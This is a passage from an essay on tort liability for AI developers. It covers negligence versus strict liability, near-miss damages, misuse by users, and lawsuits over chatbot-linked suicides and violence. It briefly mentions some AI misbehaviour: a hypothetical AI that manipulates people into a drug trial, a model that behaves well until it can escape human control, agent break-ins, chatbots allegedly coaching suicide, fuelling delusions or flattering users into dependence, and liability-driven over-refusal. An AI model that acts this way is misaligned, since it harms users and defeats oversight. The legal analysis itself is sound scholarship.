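Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a system has a 3 per cent chance of causing a loss of 50 million dollars, and a safeguard costing 2 million would cut that chance to 2 per cent. On average, the safeguard would save

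$$(0.03-0.02)\times 50\text{ million}=0.5\text{ million}.$$

That is a quarter of the safeguard's price, so a developer that leaves it out is not negligent, but would be if the safeguard cost 300,000 dollars.

Strict liability would not make the developer buy the expensive safeguard either, because even a developer that pays for every accident will not spend 2 million to save half a million. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is still 1.5 million (3 per cent of 50 million). Victims bear that loss under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

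This matters when the developer decides whether to release the system at all. Suppose the system is worth 1 million to the developer and its customers together, after all other costs.

| Millions of dollars | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer and its customers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected payments by the developer | 0 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss left with victims | 1.5 | 0 |
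| Is release worthwhile for the developer? | Yes | No |

If nobody else benefits, releasing the system makes society half a million worse off, but only strict liability gives the developer a reason not to release it.

Economists call this the activity-level argument. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated it with drivers. Even a careful driver will occasionally hit a pedestrian, but under negligence he does not have to pay, so he has no reason to consider that risk before going for a drive on a whim. Careful taxi drivers do not have to pay either, so their fares are too low and people take too many taxis. For a learning system, the level of activity might be the number of copies sold or the range of jobs it does.

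The argument for making developers pay even when they took reasonable care is strongest when the victims are strangers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning will allow for it when they decide whether to eat out, so a restaurant that is liable only for carelessness will not sell too many meals. If diners underestimate the risk, the restaurant will sell too many. A farmer can find out about the risks of a weeding robot before buying it, but his neighbour, whom it could also harm, has no say in the purchase.

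Victims can often reduce the risk too, such as by walking less beside busy roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the care each side took and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. The better rule therefore depends on whose behaviour affects the risk more.

### Can a court judge the decision to release?

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that negligence encourages only the precautions that courts can check. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because it expects that nobody could prove it needed a new one. If it had to pay for every accident, it would compare the price of a new crane with the accidents the crane would prevent. Similarly, a court could check whether a developer had hired a red team, but would struggle to say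 whether the developer should have done six more months of research before training the model. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a related argument from 1980 by Professor Rizzo, who preferred strict liability because he thought courts could not work out the efficient outcome while technology was changing.

Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system. He points out that after an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

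Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that a developer can be negligent in deciding to release a model. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would forgive a developer for releasing a dangerous model just because nobody could have predicted or prevented its behaviour.

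If keeping a system off the market would cost 1 million and prevent 1.5 million of expected harm, releasing it is negligent under the Hand formula. But to reach that verdict, a court would have to estimate what the system is worth to everyone who uses it. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate before release, with its own money at stake.

### Why the developer should pay

Besides incentives, fairness is a reason to prefer strict liability. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack in England. The engine met the legal requirements and its crew had been careful, but the owner still had to pay. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the court reasoned that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that a machine that cannot earn enough to cover that damage is "mischievous to the public and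 ought to be suppressed".

The developer can raise its prices to avoid bearing the whole cost itself. If the system in the example had 100,000 customers, the expected loss would come to 15 dollars each. This would spread the cost thinly across many users instead of leaving a few victims with large losses. It also partly answers the complaint that users share the benefits, since they would share the costs too.

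Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based liability on whether people expose one another to similar risks. Two pilots flying near each other create about equal risks, so if they collide and neither was careless, neither owes the other compensation. But a pilot endangers the people in the houses below far more than they endanger him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house, even if he flew carefully. Fletcher thought this test protected individuals better than asking whether a risk was reasonable for society as a whole.

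If a developer's agent steals a stranger's savings, the developer and the stranger are in much the same position as the pilot and the householder. The argument is less helpful when two companies ruin each other through their trading programs, because each exposed the other to the same kind of risk.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on whether the victim imposed a similar risk in return. He argues that two other considerations override this one: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The householder would probably still win on those grounds, since he could not easily move his house and gains little from the flight. A farmer who bought the weeding robot to save money has a weaker claim than his neighbour, who gained nothing from it.

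In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff suggested that it should fall on whoever was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. Under this test, a court does not have to decide what that person should have done.

Weil thinks AI companies are best placed to find ways of protecting third parties, because they can change a system's design, pay for research and test new models before release. This is usually right for a fault hidden in the weights, but a user may sometimes be able to take an easier precaution. For example, a farmer planting a new kind of lettuce could try the robot on one row before leaving it unsupervised in the field overnight.

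### Why the developer should not pay

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that a loss should stay where it falls unless there is a good reason to move it. Moving it costs money for lawyers and courts. On this view, the farmer's innocence is not enough reason to make the developer pay, because the developer may be just as innocent.

Even some people who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI think it unfair to make a developer pay however careful it was, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. But a developer that goes ahead without that guarantee knowingly risks other people's lives and property, when it could wait. Having to pay also doesn't imply guilt, just as it doesn't for a careful baker whose driver scrapes a car. The objection is still a good reason to keep compensation separate from punishment.

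A more serious problem for strict liability is that many systems benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose the system in the example is also worth 800,000 dollars to such people. Its total value is then 1.8 million, more than the expected harm of 1.5 million, so releasing it would be better. But the developer and its customers still receive only 1 million of that, so strict liability would keep the system off the market.

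Ramakrishnan argues that liability without fault could affect individual answers as well as whole products. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its chatbot should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Many people have good reasons to ask, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, it may make the chatbot refuse far more often than is good for the public. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably already driven useful products such as vaccines off the market or reduced their supply.

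He reports that Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not help with the question about medicine, because the developer would still lose money each time an answer led to a successful claim. The government would need to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would take a lot of expertise and which legislatures are unlikely to try. This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a chatbot says. It matters less for a product like the weeding robot, whose buyers receive and pay for most of the benefit.

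Strict liability may have too little effect on small developers, although people also worry that it would crush them. A company with only 1 million dollars in assets cannot lose more than that, even if its system causes a loss of 50 million. A 3 per cent chance of such a loss costs it 30,000 dollars on average, so it will still release the system from the example. A rich competitor would not release it, because it would face the full expected loss of 1.5 million. Compulsory insurance could reduce this difference.

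Strict liability may discourage developers from learning about risks that could cost them money. Negligence can do the same, but Ramakrishnan thinks evidence that a system caused harm costs its developer more under strict liability, because the claimant does not also have to prove carelessness. Companies that run a model on their own servers can keep records of how people use it. If they publish the weights instead, it is often harder to prove that their model helped with a particular cyberattack. Strict liability may therefore encourage them to publish the weights when that is the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, a court could count that choice against them.

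Strict liability also gives developers a reason to investigate. If they must pay for an accident however careful they were, they gain by finding a cheap way to prevent it. They have the least reason to look for faults they cannot repair, or for past harm that nobody has traced to them.

### Strict liability for the worst accidents

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. According to Shavell, an activity generally qualifies only if it is uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care. He thinks requiring it to be uncommon is a mistake, because this excludes dangerous activities just when many people are doing them. That requirement could exclude advanced AI as more companies develop it.

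The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat developing the most powerful models like blasting, but only when a model causes a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, if they are powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer could not use its model's unexpected behaviour as a defence.

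The institute argues that some danger remains even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove negligence when the company holds the evidence. It also objects to contracts that shift a developer's liability to smaller firms. The bill would void these contracts.

The harm may come from one event or build up over 12 months. The chatbot that recommended a lethal dose about 100 times in a billion conversations could therefore reach the threshold within a year if everyone followed its advice. But the bill would not help the farmer with the ruined field or the families of 20 people killed in a single accident. They would have to rely on existing law. The limit on computing power might also exclude a dangerous model trained unusually efficiently.

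Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend strict liability beyond catastrophes. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share liability for harm from testing or using it, including data breaches and scams. His main reason is that no safeguard can completely remove the danger to computer systems. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from having to work out from the latest research what counts as reasonable care. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this form of strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, so victims of data theft might not qualify.

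His main example, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, shows how much harm a test can do, but it is a poor example of harm that reasonable care could not have prevented. OpenAI had several warnings, so a court might well find it negligent without any new rule.

Some critics reject the comparison with dynamite, arguing that everyone knows explosives injure people, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. They would prefer lawmakers to define developers' duties and require developers to prove they were careful, as international law already requires of airlines when injured passengers make large claims. The break-ins of 2026 weaken the claim that runaway agents are only a theoretical danger. But they did far less damage than the institute's definition of a catastrophe requires, so they do not settle how likely a catastrophe is.

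### Charging for near misses

A further problem is that no developer could pay for the worst disasters. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible. If an accident would already bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the accident could be.

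Weil would therefore let courts award extra damages after a near miss, meaning an accident that suggests the developer risked a much larger one. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The company responsible would compensate them and also pay for the risk that such a deceitful system could have caused a disaster.

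Suppose near misses happen $N$ times as often as the disaster they warn of. To charge for the full expected harm, a court must add $1/N$ of the cost of the disaster to the damages for each near miss. If $M$ is the most that a developer and its insurers could pay for one near miss, the largest disaster that the rule can cover is about

$$L_{\max}=N\times M.$$

If $M$ is 10 billion dollars, the rule could cover a disaster costing 10 trillion dollars when there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, but only one costing 100 billion when there are 10. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that the method may fail if near misses are rare. They could be rare for the most worrying systems, since a model that behaved well until it could escape human control would give little warning. A court would also have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen. Even so, the proposal would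 give developers a financial reason to take small accidents seriously, and ordinary damages may be too low to do that.

### Why liability may not be enough

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability when a company could go bankrupt. In one of his examples, a developer with 5 billion dollars in assets could cause 200 billion dollars of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes, which reduce the risk of that damage from 2 per cent to 1, 0.5 or 0.1 per cent. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer can lose no more than its 5 billion.

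| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4 billion | 100 million |
| Basic | 10 million | 1% | 2 billion | 60 million |
| Advanced | 50 million | 0.5% | 1 billion | 75 million |
| Comprehensive | 200 million | 0.1% | 200 million | 205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it prevents 800 million more in expected damage than the advanced one and costs 150 million more. But under strict liability, the basic programme is best for the developer.

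Negligence improves on this if the court requires the advanced programme. The developer can then spend 50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the 60 million it can expect to lose with the basic programme. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs 200 million, so the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can encourage more care in this situation, but in his example it does not encourage enough.

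He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the victim's family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, and in a stronger version of the rule it would lose unless it proved this. Families would be spared much of the cost of proving what happened inside the company, and avoiding that cost is one of the best practical arguments for strict liability. The change would not help families if the developer could prove that it had been careful.

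Ramakrishnan thinks that liability on its own can even be counterproductive, because it can discourage developers from investigating dangers that outsiders know little about, and a company facing a ruinous claim may take bigger risks to earn the money to pay it. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that fails to investigate and disclose the harm it causes, or fails to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired such evaluators, or had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used.

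He doubts that these changes would be enough, and also wants government officials or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024, he thought strict regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now thinks they are appearing.

His conclusion fits an older analysis by Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Shavell compared the two approaches by asking who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue them, and how much each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more than regulators do, which favours liability. But they could not pay for the largest disasters, and victims may be unable to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, which favours regulation.

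### When nobody could have known

Nobody can apply the Hand formula to an unforeseeable danger, because there is no probability to put into it. The developer could not have compared the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, or included that harm in its price, so the prospect of having to pay could not have changed what the developer did.

Even existing forms of strict liability often exclude harm that was not reasonably foreseeable. Shavell notes that the American rule for dangerous activities requires a foreseeable risk, and that English law has a similar requirement. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery did not have to pay, because when the spills happened nobody could reasonably have foreseen that they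 would damage the water supply.

A developer may be able to predict the total cost of surprises it cannot predict individually. A company whose weeding robots serve many farms can learn from experience roughly how many crops they will ruin in a year and add a little to every bill to cover the loss. This approach does not work for the first disaster of its kind. In a 2012 case that Ramakrishnan cites, California's Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards" in other companies' products.

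Some precautions also help against unknown dangers. A developer that tries a new robot on 100 farms before selling it to 10,000 will limit the damage from any fault that appears early. Strict liability encourages this, because the developer has to pay for every ruined field. But a gradual release would not have saved the field of coated lettuces, because the coating came later.

Only some of the fairness arguments depend on foresight. Calabresi's is much weaker when nobody suspects the danger, because people can't then choose to avoid it. Fletcher's is somewhat weaker, because he accepted unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. The argument from profit in *Powell v Fall* is unaffected, because a machine's owner and users profit from it whether or not anyone knows all its dangers.

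This argument supports the neighbour's claim better than the farmer's, because the farmer chose the robot and had two seasons of cheap weeding from it. It also doesn't require the developer to pay the neighbour directly. A fund that charged a few dollars for every robot sold would make the people who gain from the robots cover the damage, without treating a careful developer as if it had done something wrong.

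## Should developers answer for what users do with the system?

If a farmhand with a grudge sent the weeding robot to cut down the neighbour's seedlings, most people would blame the farmhand, not the developer. Hart and Honoré explained this reaction in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that lawyers and ordinary people alike treat a free, deliberate and informed act as breaking the link between the harm and what others did earlier. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to go out, a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. On their view, the stranger caused the forest fire, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

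A user's act breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm only if it is free and informed, so the act of a small child, a person under threat or someone with severe delusions may not break it. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions of people who then harmed themselves or others, and in those cases the developer can't avoid responsibility just by pointing to the user's choice.

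### When the link survives

Sometimes a person has a duty to prevent the very wrong that someone else commits. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Reeves* (1999), about a man who died by suicide in a London police cell. The police knew he was at risk, so they could not rely on his own deliberate act as a defence, but the judges halved the damages to reflect his part in his death.

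Knowing of a danger can create such a duty. In 1969 a student in California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he killed her two months later. The state's highest court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Some courts elsewhere have disagreed, including a Florida appeals court that declined to follow the decision in 1991.

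Foreseeability is a weaker ground for holding developers responsible. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that companies developing civilian AI are morally responsible for its reasonably foreseeable use in conflicts, though precautions can reduce that responsibility. As a legal rule, this would cover almost any product that sells in large numbers, because somebody will foreseeably misuse it. The American *Restatement* accepts that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits another person's wrongdoing, but its commentary, which Ramakrishnan quotes, warns against sending every such claim to a jury. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence.

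### Guns, cars and fertiliser

*Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) starts from the choice of whether the law should make the shooter, the shop that sold the gun, or the company that made it pay for a school shooting. American law mostly holds the shooter liable. A 2005 federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products, except when a seller supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. In 2012 Janet Delana phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her daughter, who had a severe mental illness. Two days later the shop sold her daughter a gun, which the daughter used to kill her father. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed Delana's claim to go ahead in 2016.

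Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that such general knowledge was not enough, because Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers were helping those dealers break the law.

AI developers have no equivalent of the 2005 statute, and they also have more control. The shop could not have disabled the gun after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every request and can refuse the next one. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. But a chatbot has far more harmless uses than a gun, so restricting it would inconvenience many more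 innocent people.

Cars are closer to a general-purpose model in that respect. Dealers need not investigate their customers, but manufacturers must allow for bad driving when they design the car. In *Larsen v General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it had no such duty because nobody intends a car to crash. A federal appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The manufacturer has to pay only for the extra injury that the bad design caused. The comparison fails for a chatbot that encourages its user, since a car does not suggest what its driver should do.

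Fertiliser is useful to farmers but can also be made into bombs. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued fertiliser manufacturers for failing to make their product harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the bombers had altered the product and their crime was too remote from its sale. European Union legislators have since gone further than the court, requiring sellers of certain chemicals to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

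Ramakrishnan gives an example similar to the fertiliser case, in which a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing the model. This seems right if the beginner asked only for programming lessons. But a chatbot's user may describe the crime in detail and ask for help with it, whereas fertiliser makers usually sell through middlemen and never meet the bomber.

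### Online platforms

Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Dean Ball, who fears that lawsuits could stifle AI, concedes in his Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that this law does not cover software in general. One of his examples is a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast the user was moving. Parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the claim because it concerned the company's own design, not anything a user had posted. A chatbot's developer would find it harder than a website to rely on Section 230, because the chatbot itself composes the harmful reply.

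Platforms can still win on other grounds. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist group's attack merely by hosting and recommending the group's material as they did everyone else's. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that four school districts failed to revive negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. Those rulings protect companies from claims only distantly connected to the original harm, but they are less help against a claim by the family of a user whom the system addressed directly.

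Ball would prefer developers and their business customers to divide the risk by contract, with the developer receiving protection from lawsuits in return. This could work well between two companies, but victims of misuse are often not parties to the contract. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for these victims, though they would have no part in negotiating the terms.

### The Raine case

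In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son during months of conversation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

In its answer, filed in November, OpenAI attributed the harm to the boy's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. OpenAI's terms forbid anyone under 18 to use the chatbot without a parent's consent, and forbid all users to use it for self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said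 he had told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest part of OpenAI's plea. A company that bans a use in its terms, tests its models' answers on suicide and trains them to recommend help has plainly foreseen that some users will be suicidal. The 100 referrals may show that the safeguards worked as well as anyone could expect, or that the system repeatedly detected that a child was in danger and carried on the conversation. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, because the boy's earlier history makes it harder to establish what difference the chatbot made. A court following the reasoning in *Reeves* could accept some of that argument and still hold the company partly liable.

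It also matters what the chatbot said. Ramakrishnan would make it easier to sue over a model that encourages suicide. He compares such a model with one that gives factual information to a lawyer who truthfully says he is researching liability, but who later uses the information to harm himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would apply strict liability for the lawyer's death. If the Raine family can prove coaching, their case is much closer to a malfunction than to misuse.

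No jury has had to decide this question yet. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', so that one court could handle their common questions. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), left at least one more suit for the coordinating judge to consider later. In August 2026 that judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the families' cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

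### Violence against other people

Other suits concern users who killed or planned to kill someone else. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a federal judge's refusal to pause a case over two deaths while the California proceedings continue. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports an allegation that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to murder him. If this is true, the same conversation involved both a malfunction and a crime, and the woman's intention would not excuse the chatbot's part in forming it.

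In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

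A developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as knowing about a threat. OpenAI's computers process every message, but that doesn't mean the company knows what each one says in the way a psychologist knows what a patient has confessed. Companies can use software to look for threats, but this is difficult because real threats are rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged users will be dangerous. Reporting all of them to the police would be a serious intrusion and would probably overwhelm the police.

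This is a good argument against a general duty to warn, but a weaker one against a duty to stop helping. A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request without anyone calling the police, and a mistaken refusal does much less damage than a mistaken arrest. So OpenAI's motion would be more persuasive if the gunman's questions looked innocent at the time than if he had revealed his purpose.

States suing OpenAI avoid much of the argument about intervening wrongdoers by targeting the company's own statements. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. Florida had filed a similar one in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying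 its products were safe when they were not. A state can show that such a statement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The complaints cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, safeguards that users can easily bypass, and flattery that builds dependence. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Terrible cases alone do not prove deception, because a product can be reasonably safe and still fail some of its many users. The states will have to show what OpenAI promised and what it knew at the time.

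### Designing for the users a product will have

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that manufacturers should usually pay for misuse, even when it is deliberate. He starts with a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. Blaming the pilots did not stop the accidents, but attaching a small rubber wheel to one of the levers did.

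Wentworth thinks misuse is just as predictable across a large number of users. If one person in 100,000 would try to commit fraud with a chatbot, a chatbot with a billion users has 10,000 would-be fraudsters. Only the developer can make fraud harder for all of them at once. Like Calabresi, he would generally place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and he expects this to be the manufacturer for a widely available product.

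He denies that this would drive useful products off the market. A railway that must pay for crops its sparks set on fire can keep running if its trains are worth more than the crops. The maker of an image editor could charge slightly more, or add code to stop people from forging driving licences. His best historical example is compensation for injuries at work. Once employers had to pay whether or not they were at fault, they kept hiring, but they also put guards on machinery and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell.

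Readers of the essay objected that malice is different from error. The rubber wheel worked because no pilot was trying to defeat it, whereas a fraudster will look for a way round any safeguard. It also takes no effort for the fraudster to refrain from fraud. And victims can sometimes protect themselves more easily than a manufacturer can protect them, since it is easier to lock up an heirloom than to make a rucksack that cannot carry stolen goods.

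Wentworth replied that the manufacturer should pay the victim and then be able to sue the wrongdoer. This changes the outcome mainly when the wrongdoer cannot be found or cannot pay. A mass shooter, for example, can do far more damage than he could ever pay for, and Wentworth thinks anyone selling a product that dangerous should have to know the customer or insure everyone else against the harm that customer might do. His argument is convincing for abilities that let one person do enormous damage, but much less so for the programming lessons, where the developer could prevent the theft only by refusing to teach thousands of honest pupils.

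### When attackers and defenders use the same model

A bank can use AI to find weaknesses in its software, and a thief can use the same AI to exploit them. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled how much liability the provider should bear in such cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) gives his main results, including the surprising finding that liability can make society better off even while it increases harm.

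A simple contest shows how this can happen. The figures below are only an illustration and are not Gans's own. Suppose a thief buys an amount $a$ of AI and a bank buys $d$, both at price $c$, and the chance of a successful theft is $a/(a+d)$. The thief would gain $V$ and the bank would lose $L$. Each keeps buying until the last unit is worth no more than its price, so

$$\frac{Vd}{(a+d)^2}=c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{La}{(a+d)^2}=c.$$

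Dividing one equation by the other gives $a/d=V/L$, and the chance of a successful theft is therefore

$$\frac{a}{a+d}=\frac{V}{V+L}.$$

The price of AI doesn't affect the thief's chance of success, because if AI becomes more expensive, both sides buy less in the same proportion. A higher price does, however, reduce the computing they use in a race that neither was winning.

Liability leads the provider to charge more to cover the claims it expects to pay. It also compensates the bank, which then has less to lose and spends less on defence. Suppose the thief would gain 1 million dollars and the bank would lose 3 million. The table compares no liability with a rule under which the provider repays a fifth of the bank's loss and raises its price by a quarter.

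| Millions of dollars, except the chance of theft | No liability | Partial liability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the bank would bear itself | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Chance of a successful theft | 25% | 29% |
| Expected loss from theft, whoever bears it | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Cost of the computing both sides use | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Total cost | 1.50 | 1.45 |

Thefts become more common, but the saving in computing is larger than the extra loss. The table leaves out ordinary customers, some of whom will stop using AI because of the higher price. If enough of them stop, the gain disappears. Gans finds that the best level of liability balances these effects. When a single provider controls the market and access to cybersecurity tools is fixed, partial liability may be best, but full liability is never best if the service is worth providing.

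Safeguards that block attackers without hindering ordinary users change the result. When competition is strong, society does best if every provider adopts them, but a provider gains by removing its own if liability is too low. High enough liability can prevent this when there are many productive users. A law requiring every provider to adopt them would also prevent this, and would make liability unnecessary in the model.

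Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers giving defenders a head start through early access to a model. A defender, such as a bank, searches for unknown flaws and repairs those it finds, while an attacker needs to find only one. In the main case he studies, where few flaws are exposed at the outset, full liability is the best rule if the head start is long enough. But delay also keeps a useful model from everyone else, so a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. Anthropic has released one powerful model to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely.

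These models are a useful corrective to Wentworth, who pays less attention to how compensation affects victims' own precautions. They apply best to companies that can defend themselves. A teenager in distress or a student on campus is not buying AI to compete with an attacker, and nobody would expect either to become careless because a court might award damages. Adding up costs also treats a dollar saved on computing as equal to a dollar stolen, which a victim could reasonably reject.

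### Knowledge, power and contribution

The case for holding a developer responsible for a user's misuse is stronger when the developer knew more about the user or that kind of misuse, when it could have prevented the harm without blocking many innocent people, and when the system added more to what the wrongdoer could already do.

The last can be put as a fraction. If a wrongdoer would have succeeded with probability $p_0$ without the system and $p_1$ with it, the system's share of the risk is

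$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}.$$

If a chatbot raises a practised swindler's chance of success from 4 to 5 per cent, its share is a fifth. If it raises a beginner's chance of breaking into a hospital's network from 0.1 to 5 per cent, its share is 98 per cent. Courts do not usually calculate such a figure, and nobody can precisely measure $p_0$, the chance of success without the chatbot. But the idea resembles the rule that a car manufacturer pays only for the extra injury a defect causes in a crash. The chatbot's encouragement counts too, because a person who already has the means to do harm may still lack the resolve.

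| Case | Knowledge | Power to prevent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun shop that the mother had warned | Specific | High, by refusing the sale | Large, unless the daughter could easily have bought a gun elsewhere |
| Model that taught a future thief to program | None about the pupil | Low, without refusing honest pupils | Moderate, since other courses exist |
| Chatbot whose user openly describes a planned attack | Specific, if the developer's systems recognise it | High, by refusing to help | Depends on its replies |

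A developer is most responsible for what users do when it both knows about a danger and can reduce it. A developer that knows about a danger but cannot reduce it has little to answer for after release, and one that could easily have stopped a user may still be blameless if the user's requests looked ordinary. But a developer should not avoid responsibility by choosing not to monitor use, so any judgement of blame must also consider what reasonable monitoring would have revealed.

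### Models that anyone can download

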